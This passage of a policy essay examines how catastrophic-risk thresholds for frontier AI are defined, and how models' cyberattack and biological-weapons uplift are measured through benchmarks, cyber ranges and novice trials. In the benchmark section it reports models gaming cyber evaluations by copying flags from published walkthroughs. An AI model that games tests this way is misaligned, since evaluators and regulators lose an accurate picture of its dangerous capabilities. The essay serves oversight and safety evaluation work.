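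Testing steps one at a time can also miss the larger danger. Suppose a regulator flags any model that raises the chance of success at any step to 0.9. This rule flags the model that helps with one step but not the model that helps moderately with all five, although the second raises the overall chance of success more than ten times as much.

Setting a threshold also requires an estimate of how many attacks will be attempted and a decision about how many extra successes to tolerate. Suppose officials expect 20 groups a year to attempt this attack and decide to tolerate one extra success in ten years. That is one extra success in 200 attempts, so a model may raise the success rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. The model that helps with one step falls just under that limit. The model that helps with all five would add about 15 successes over the ten years. How many extra successes to tolerate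 is a political choice, and for biological attacks the estimated number of attempts is little better than a guess.

These calculations assume that the steps are independent, but they aren't, because people who are good at one technical task tend to be good at others. In the extreme case, 30% of actors can do every step and the other 70% can do none. Each step still has a success rate of 0.3, but the overall chance is now 30%, more than a hundred times the earlier figure. Raising one step's success rate to 0.9 would not change the overall chance, because the actors it helps would fail at the other four steps. Raising all five rates to 0.6, by making another 30% of actors fully competent, would double the overall chance instead of multiplying it by 32.

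Retries matter about as much. An actor who gets three tries at each of five steps, with a 0.3 chance of success per try, succeeds at a given step about 66% of the time and completes all five about 12% of the time. The threat model therefore includes the actor's money and patience, and the risk that a failed try uses up materials or alerts the police. An AI model could help just by making each try quicker.

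Separate tests also miss mistakes that carry over from one step to the next. If testers give volunteers a perfect result from step two and ask them to do step three, the test won't detect a hidden mistake in step two that would have ruined the later steps. An actor may also find a route with only four steps. A test that runs several steps in sequence captures more of these possibilities, but it is much easier to arrange for a simulated network than for biology.

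### Compared with what?

The value of p₀, which the discussion so far has treated as given, depends on what counts as "otherwise available." Suppose an actor has a 1% chance of success with the internet alone, 4% with a 2023 chatbot, 10% with the best open-weight model anyone can download today, and 12% with the new model under test.

| Baseline | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12 | 11 points |
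| Model from 2023 | 3 | 8 points |
| Best open-weight model today | 1.2 | 2 points |

A developer who wants to release the model will prefer the bottom row, and that choice is defensible because the row measures what the release would change. If the actor can already download something nearly as good, blocking the new model prevents very little.

A moving baseline can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the actor's chance of success by a fifth over the one before. After ten releases the chance is about six times as high, though every developer could truthfully have reported a small effect.

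A baseline fixed at a past date avoids this. OpenAI's biological threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares it with the best AI models of 2023. But a fixed baseline also becomes less useful over time. Eventually nearly every new model will exceed it, including models weaker than ones already free to download, so it will no longer distinguish the releases that add danger. It also gets harder to test against, because a control group limited to the tools of 2021 would need a search engine without AI answers and a web without AI text.

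Using both baselines would be sensible. The fixed baseline can be used to decide whether a model needs strong safeguards, and the current one can inform a decision about blocking it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly takes this approach. The company promises to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when that risk is significant even if rival models pose much the same danger. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

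The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act excludes from catastrophic risk any information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (roughly, any general-purpose AI model). The baseline therefore remains the internet without AI, and a developer couldn't excuse its model by pointing to a downloadable rival that gives the same answers.

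Another clause in the same definition makes this less clear. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "assistance that is not publicly available", and this clause makes no exception for help from other AI models. A developer could argue that any help an open-weight model will give to anyone is publicly available. Regulators or a court would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

The exclusion also covers only information. A model that works out why a user's experiment failed, or that writes and runs an attack itself, does work that a library can't. Many cases are harder to classify. For example, it is unclear whether facts scattered across fifty articles are "substantially similar" to one plan that puts them in order for a particular user, or whether a website counts as a source other than a foundation model if someone pastes a chatbot's answer on it. The Commerce Department could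 answer such questions with examples, preferably before the first dispute.

### Could an outsider apply the current thresholds?

OpenAI publishes two sets of thresholds. Its Preparedness Framework uses High and Critical, and its governance framework uses numbered tiers. Tier 3 for cyber matches Critical almost word for word, and Tier 2 seems to correspond to High. Anthropic calls its threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2.

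| Threshold | Actor | What the model must make possible | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Tier 2, cyber | Small organisations | Attacks on a larger scale, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets | None |
| OpenAI Tier 3, cyber | The model, with little or no human help | Exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or new attack strategies from start to finish | None |
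| OpenAI Tier 2, biological and chemical | Novices with a basic technical background | Creating known threats | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Tier 3, biological and chemical | Experts, or the model with equipment | A highly dangerous new threat, or full production of a regulated or new biological one without human help | None |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with, say, an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | None |
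| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with, say, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Doing without the world-leading specialists that a new weapon would otherwise require | Best AI models of 2023 |
| FRONTIER Act | Any | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Public sources other than foundation models |

None of these thresholds includes a probability. The companies use words like "substantial", "meaningful" and "significantly", so two honest evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

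The Critical cyber threshold is the easiest to check, though only in part. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) requires working zero-day exploits (ways to use flaws unknown to the software's maker) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". An outsider can establish that an exploit works and that nobody helped, but would have to guess whether "many" means five systems or fifty, and which systems are critical. The plain-language version in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* requires only that the systems be many and well protected. A model that could break into ordinary office software but not into a power grid might therefore meet the plain-language version but not the other.

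OpenAI's descriptions of High differ more. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI writes that a model is High if it can develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. That description clearly covers a model that greatly helps skilled intruders but automates nothing. The Tier 2 wording concerns bottlenecks that hold back small organisations, so it only arguably covers such a model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, had already raised concerns about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones, and said that the framework contained almost nothing about the tests themselves.

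The standard of proof can matter more than the wording of the threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in a coming model, and it tightened its controls on that basis. An outsider could reach that conclusion about a strong model with fairly little evidence, but would need far more to show that the model had definitely crossed the threshold. A regulator that copied the threshold without the standard of proof would leave out part of what determines when the controls apply.

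For biology, OpenAI's Tier 2 comes closest to describing an experiment, in which evaluators compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the tools of 2021. Evaluators would still have to choose a harmless substitute task and decide how large a gap is "meaningful". Anthropic's CB-1 concerns a similar actor but states no baseline, and it requires that the model help with deploying a weapon as well as with making or obtaining one. A model that helped novices only with production could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

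CB-2 has the most detail. Anthropic explains in footnotes that it means harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and that the specialists in question may number in the hundreds. But an outside evaluator would need help from some of those specialists to judge whether the model can replace them.

The wording also changed within months. In the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The May revision lowered the scale of harm but raised the required ability from giving significant help to replacing a specialist. A model that sped up an expert team without replacing anyone might have met the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic (2026) explains in its version log that the change was meant "to better track the threat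 model of concern". The new wording may well do that, but an evaluator who had begun a study in April would have had to redesign it.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, though the company addresses legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. The FRONTIER Act's threshold covers every developer equally and is fairly easy to apply after a disaster, when officials can count the casualties. Its weakness is that an evaluator would have to forecast them before release, and the bill's only test is whether the risk is "foreseeable and material".

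### Who should write them

The developer knows its model best and can act fastest. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance and instead required staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, partly because its most accurate tests changed often. A law that listed specific tests would probably be out of date before it took effect.

But a developer can also change a threshold just as a model approaches it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began revising its Preparedness Framework after a model neared the Critical cyber level. The company was also adding monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead, so it was not simply loosening its rules. Still, outsiders should not have to rely on the company's word about why it is revising the framework.

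Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would set their own risk thresholds. An organisation applying for a licence as an IVO would propose the benchmarks and methods for assessing very large developers, and could lose the licence if technology made those methods obsolete. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the developers' frameworks and for the assessments, and would have to review the framework requirements every year. This leaves room for new methods, but two companies with equally dangerous models could have different thresholds unless the minimum requirements are specific enough to prevent it.

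OpenAI wants international standards, which it argues could supply common definitions of good evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a more concrete proposal from December to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities. OpenAI would set the limits mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations.

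Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that testers can obtain without handling anything dangerous. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Nor is a perplexity value tied to any particular actor, attack or baseline. At best, perplexity could replace training compute as a first filter.

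Regulators have the authority to set thresholds but not enough knowledge to do it well. Khan objects that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation and liability depend on the term. She also objects that the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, would develop its methods with the companies it measures. She warns that an agency that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the party with the most technical skill. Public notice and comment would guard against this but slow every revision. Khan thinks the government could acquire the methods and staff to do the work alone, and that joint development is a choice made for speed. Anthropic favours having third parties decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

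Different bodies should probably set different parts of a threshold. Legislators or a regulator should openly set the actor, the baseline and the tolerable increase in risk, and change them rarely. These are judgements about what the public should have to bear, and developers have no special claim to make them. A technical body, such as an agency or standards organisation, could then choose the tasks and passing scores and revise them as models improve, with developers supplying evidence and objections. Much of this technical detail would have to stay confidential, because a published list of tasks would show developers what to train for and, in biology, could show an attacker which steps matter most.

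## Measuring what a model can do in cyberattacks

An evaluator can test how close a model is to a cyber threshold by asking it questions, setting it hacking puzzles, having it attack real software, or giving it a simulated company network to break into. These methods are ordered roughly from least to most realistic, and the more realistic ones take more work to build. UK AISI has moved from questions to simulated networks since 2023 to keep pace with the models, according to its April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Two years before that report, the best models could barely finish beginner-level tasks.

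### Question sets

In a question test, the model answers hundreds of questions and software scores the answers. UK AISI calls this a common way to assess ability quickly. One question might ask which of four server settings would let a stranger read a company's files. The test takes minutes and probably costs a few dollars.

Evaluators have to correct multiple-choice scores for guessing. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random among four options for the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average. A score of 70% therefore means it can answer about 60% without guessing.

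A high score on a question set shows that the model knows the facts of the field, but not that it can use them, for example by noticing that an attack has failed and trying another way. A very low score is more informative, as with other proxy tests. Question sets are therefore a reasonable first check on a small or unfamiliar model, but are of little use for a frontier one.

### Capture-the-flag puzzles

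In a capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle, evaluators build a small computer system with a security flaw and hide a string of characters, called the flag, behind that flaw. The model gets hacking tools and has to find the flaw, exploit it and submit the flag. Software can score the attempt because the submitted string is either right or wrong.

UK AISI has a suite of 96 narrow tasks like these. For comparisons over time it uses 70 of them, which it describes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, with up to 50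 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write.)

The puzzles are cheap to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 about $6.

A high puzzle score shows that a model has particular skills, such as working out what a program does without its source code. But a real attacker, unlike a model solving a puzzle, can't be sure there is a flaw to find. The score also doesn't show whether the model can combine its skills. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors. It concludes that single-task tests underestimate operational risk. But puzzle scores seem to overstate the risk from a model with this weakness.

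### Attacks on real software

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Real attackers are in a similar position when a software maker has published a repair that many users haven't installed. An attack can earn up to 16 flags for steps ranging from crashing the program to running any command the attacker likes (arbitrary code execution), so the score shows how far a model got even if it didn't finish.

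CAISSI has published ExploitBench scores alongside results from CTF-Archive, its own benchmark of difficult puzzles from an Arizona State University platform. The scores below come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which the centre released in July under its old name, CAISI.

| Model | ExploitBench, flags captured | CTF-Archive, puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
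| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 did best on the puzzles, while Mythos Preview was well ahead on the browser flaws. A regulator that used only one of these tests could misjudge which model is most capable of cyberattacks. CAISSI had the outer filters of the American models switched off but left every model's trained refusals in place, so some scores may be too low.

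To compare models over time, CAISSI combines several benchmarks using a statistical method that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. A gain of 400 points on its scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance with 400 more points. By this measure, GLM-5.2 in June 2026 was about as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had been in February.

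CAISI's 2025 report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek used two older cyber benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five fields, including cyber, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models overall.

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish its weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the strongest models did for an average of 20 of the benchmark's 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, so a difference of two or three points between reports is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

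In ExploitBench, the evaluators have already found the flaw. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark instead gives the model current off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted flaw, and a goal that testers can verify. It doesn't prescribe how to reach that goal. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra found several zero-days (previously unknown flaws), including one in a widely used database system, and Irregular is reporting them to the products' makers.

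Irregular grades the challenges by predicted difficulty, and the predictions were only partly right. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. A regulator that set its threshold at one of these grades would rely on human guesses about which challenges are hard for models.

A high score on real products is stronger evidence of danger than solving any puzzle, but how strong depends on the test conditions. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's protective layers, so the flaw Astra found there would not by itself compromise an ordinary user's browser. Astra also never succeeded against a fully hardened target.

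OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) nevertheless places Astra at the company's Critical level. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the IT company noze, Astra could run its own code in hardened browsers in expert-led assessments without the product's safeguards. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". A law that uses the word would have to define it, preferably by listing the protections that must be on during the test.

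These tests need more staff than puzzles do because someone has to confirm that an attack on a real product works, check that it is new, and report it to the maker before anyone else learns of it.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must map the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, work out how unfamiliar programs function and move from machine to machine. UK AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

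The model works with no person to correct it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the set-up as a standard agent program that has common security tools and condenses the record of its work when an attempt runs long. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens. Evaluators group the steps into nine milestones, count how many steps the model completes, and note whether it reaches the end.

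| Results published | Model | Complete attacks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| July 2026 | Most capable US models | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

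Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the May results, in which a later version of the same model succeeded twice as often. UK AISI notes that such jumps do not always require a new release, so the FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification might miss them. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished the range. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 on average came close to completing it.

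Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase the number of complete attacks. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish three attempts in ten, and 98.4% to finish six. With so few attempts, the number also varies by chance.

The range is cheap to use once it is built. UK AISI estimates that a full-length attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with either Claude model would cost about $850.

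UK AISI concludes from the first result that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. The range has no security staff responding to intrusions and no defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alerts. Its designers also made sure a route to the database exists.

On a network without defenders, an attacker whose attempt fails loses only some computing time and can try again. Kimi K3 finished one attempt in ten. At that rate, someone who ran it ten times on such a network would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a monitored network, defenders might remove the attacker after the first failed attempt, which would prevent the other nine.

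When a model fails on the range, UK AISI cannot always tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office network, so the test did not measure its ability to attack machinery. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

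Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from outside government, has ten multi-stage scenarios. GPT-6 Astra finished nine of them at least once and succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI has since compared a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs of seven models.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders, and UK AISI plans ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response. Testing against active defenders seems to be the most important gap to fill. The hypothetical gang in the last section, for example, usually gets into a network and then gets caught, but existing ranges leave out the stage where it gets caught.

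### Task length as a measure of ability

UK AISI also reports cyber ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. UK AISI timed experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

Evaluators obtain a horizon by running a model on tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to its successes and failures. A common choice is the logistic curve

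P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. UK AISI concentrates on 80% success, and on this curve the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/k). If h is 64 minutes and k is 1, the 80% horizon is 16 minutes.

UK AISI's estimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% time horizon is also 16 minutes, with 2.5 million tokens per task. The estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete some that take people a long time.

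UK AISI estimates the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Horizons would grow almost threefold a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. UK AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from the results of METR, a nonprofit that measures horizons for software engineering.

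Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a horizon of 16 minutes would take more than two years to reach 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the suite. About six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best models at hacking, so this comparison exaggerates the jump, but the jump was still large. UK AISI doesn't know whether it was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

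The suite is now too easy to measure the best models' horizons reliably. Evaluators can estimate where a model's success rate falls only if it fails some tasks. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, the newest models fail so few that UK AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do. They are useful for warning governments that abilities are growing quickly, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a particular model may go on sale.

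### Worn-out tests, leaked answers and bigger budgets

A regulator can't use a test to tell which new model is more dangerous if they all get nearly full marks. Anthropic began its cyber evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and has since added harder benchmarks. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, models are starting to reach the ceiling on many tests of single cyber skills. In Irregular's own set of single tasks, Astra scored 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% on evading detection, where its predecessor scored 51%. Averaging the three scores would have hidden how little the model had improved at evading detection.

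Public tests also become less reliable as their answers spread. When CAISI examined the records of its Cybench runs, it found that GPT-5 had solved three puzzles by finding the answers online, and OpenAI's o3 had solved one that way. In one case, GPT-5 copied the flag from a published walkthrough. Four cases would not change a ranking much, but they show that a correct flag doesn't prove that the model did the hacking. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

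A model may also have learned the answers in training, which cutting off its internet access can't prevent. OpenAI tried to avoid this by rebuilding ExploitBench with flaws from June to August 2026. According to noze, Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 11.5%. Leaked answers may explain much of the drop, though the new flaws may also be harder. Astra scored more than three times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, though the two looked fairly close on the original.

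RAND saw a less obvious kind of leak, in which one model used the progress another model had already made on the same target. Real attackers could benefit in the same way from an intrusion that nobody has fully cleaned up. To prevent this leak in tests, evaluators have to rebuild the target from scratch before each attempt.

The computing budget affects all of these results. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and UK AISI expects it would have got further with more tokens. Newer models gain the most from large budgets, so a low limit also makes progress look slower than it is.

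An attacker may be able to spend much more than the test allows. At $85 an attempt, a gang with $50,000 could pay for nearly 600 full-length attempts with Claude Opus 4.6. A test result therefore means little unless the budget is reported with it, and an evaluator who reports that a model "cannot" complete an attack should say how much computing the model was allowed to use.

Even an accurate test score may be a weak predictor of harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it doesn't show that the tests are wrong. The public version of GPT-5.5 has safeguards that the evaluators had switched off, and criminals need time to adopt new tools.

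### The same skill in defence

Defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and security teams often show that a flaw is serious by building a working attack. UK AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. A hospital's security staff might therefore want a model that scores high on ExploitBench or FrontierCyber as much as a criminal would.

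*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays Drew Breunig's argument that security is becoming a spending contest, in which a defender must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. The argument fits the finding that results improve with budget. But defenders also have some advantages, since they can read their own source code and release one fix for all users, although the fix protects only those who install it.

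High scores on attack tests also do not guarantee success in defence. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab*, which reports on trials of frontier models in public-sector cyber defence, cautions that simulated environments give a limited picture of real use.

A regulator can't justify blocking a model on its cyber score alone. The decision also depends on who would get access and how quickly defenders could use the model before attackers do. Some tests measure skills that are more useful for attack than for defense. Staying hidden on a monitored network, for example, matters much more to an intruder than to someone fixing their own software, which is another reason to build cyber ranges that include defenders.

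### What a minimum set could contain

Developers already run several of these tests themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic reported results from ExploitBench, ExploitGym and two other tests for its newest models. But companies can run the same test under different rules. For example, noze points out that Z.ai reports the number of ExploitGym tasks solved within time limits adjusted to each model's speed, while OpenAI reports a plain percentage, so readers can't compare the two results. A mandate would add the most by having an outside evaluator run the same tests in the same way on every covered model.

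A reasonable minimum today would be:

- An exploit test on real software, scored in stages like ExploitBench, with flaws from the previous three months or so. The evaluator would replace them for each round and keep them private until then.
- A search for unknown flaws in current products with their normal protections switched on. The evaluator would need an agreed way to report what the model finds.
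- At least two cyber ranges with different kinds of network, ten or more attempts on each, and a fresh copy of the network every time. One range should have working monitoring, and the score should include how often the model set it off.
- Two computing budgets for every test. A fixed budget allows comparison with older models, and a much larger one approximates what a serious attacker could afford.
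- A review of the records for cheating. CAISSI suggests using AI tools to help people read them, stating the rules clearly in the task, and closing loopholes in its design.

Question sets and public puzzles could remain a cheap first check for developers whose models are probably far below the frontier. If such a model did surprisingly well, it would then take the full set of tests.

Computing would be a small part of the cost. Ten full-length attempts on each of three ranges would cost about $2,550 at Claude Opus 4.6's prices, and a company that spends $1 billion on AI could easily afford even ten times that. People who can build new ranges, collect fresh flaws and read the records are scarce, and they would have to repeat much of that work every few months. Congress or the regulator would also have to pay someone to build the defended range, because a law can't require developers to pass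 a test that doesn't yet exist.

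## Measuring what a model adds to biological weapons risk

Because evaluators can't test a biological weapon, they estimate a model's contribution in four ways. They ask the model written questions about laboratory work, have experts grade plans that people wrote with its help, give it design problems to solve in biological software, and watch novices use it in a laboratory. The written tests are the easiest to repeat and have given the most alarming results, but the only large laboratory trial so far found no clear effect.

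### Written questions about failed experiments

The nonprofit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a widely used written test. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that the test therefore measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not whether a model could help with an attack from start to finish.

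About three dozen leading virologists took parts of the test and averaged 22%. The scoring is harsh, so this result is less poor than it sounds. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question on tests of this kind lists between four and ten statements, and the test-taker has to identify every correct one. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a seven-statement question right only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). The latest models score 55% to 61%, which on the same assumptions means judging 92% or 93% of statements correctly. The models are still clearly better than the experts, but the gap is smaller than it looks from the headline scores.

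Two VCT scores may also come from different questions. Beam's developer tested its model only on questions without images, which were 107 of the 279 it counts in the full benchmark. A regulator that required a VCT score would have to specify the version of the benchmark and the subset of questions.

Until recently, a low score on such a test was an easy way to show that a model couldn't help much. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), in a post by a co-author of the laboratory trial described below. Models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so these tests can no longer rule out that a frontier model could help substantially.

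Zhang and colleagues tested whether people can use this knowledge. They gave novices up to 13 hours on written and computer tasks, either with several mid-2025 models or with only the internet. On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7% and novices without them scored 5.1%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%, and experts scored 31.0%.

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate across all the tasks (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4 times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The study was also small. Ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written tests, and 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds did the computer tasks, typically one task each.

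On one task, for which every participant received the key scientific paper, the group with models scored slightly lower than the group without them, 53.4% against 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search the literature, where a model might have helped most.

### Plans that experts grade

A plan-writing trial tests whether people can combine individual steps into a complete plan for a difficult piece of virology. Participants write the plan with or without a model, but do not carry it out. Graders score each plan and count its critical failures, which are mistakes serious enough to make the project fail.

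Anthropic ran a trial of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, a summary of the model's system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model), gives average scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 when Mythos Preview worked as an agent. Plans by people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

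The risk comes from a model's best plans, which an average can hide. A plan with four critical failures won't work, but a model that averages about four may still produce some plans with none. If failures were scattered at random (a Poisson distribution), about 1.4% of plans would have no critical failures at an average of 4.3, compared with 0.14% at an average of 6.6, so the newer model would produce such plans ten times as often. These percentages are only an illustration, because real mistakes aren't random and weak writers make more of them than strong ones. An evaluator should report how many plans had no critical failures as well as the average.

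Graders can also miss a mistake that would be obvious in the lab, or mark down an unusual approach that would have worked. These trials have often been very small, too. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Even so, Anthropic's own trials contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

### Design problems in software

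Much of modern biology is done on a computer before laboratory work begins, and evaluators can test models on this computer work much as they test them on hacking. They give an agent software, data and a goal, then check its output automatically. Most of these tests work as well with ordinary research material as with dangerous material.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on three tasks: writing code for a laboratory robot, designing DNA fragments for assembly, and evading the screening that DNA suppliers use. Every agent beat the median expert on all three. The agents did best where they could draw on published knowledge and well-documented procedures, and worse on a task that needed new reasoning. In three experiments, the team also ran scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequences. This shows that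 good results on a computer can carry over to the laboratory, at least when a robot does the physical work.

Models do much worse on a harder test, *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026). It uses 50 requests, taken from real laboratory notebooks, for circular pieces of DNA that biologists routinely build. An agent receives a request and a list of available materials and writes a complete procedure, which a simulator carries out. The agent passes only if the result is a single product that matches the target exactly. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 27%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 19% and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 16%.

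Failed procedures often contained much correct work but were ruined by a few bad decisions. Astra solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once in ten attempts. That would matter far more to someone who can recognise the correct procedure among ten than to a novice who can't. Sivakumar and colleagues, most of whom work for the laboratory-software company Benchling or for DNAForge, therefore treat the best-of-ten result as an upper bound.

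### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

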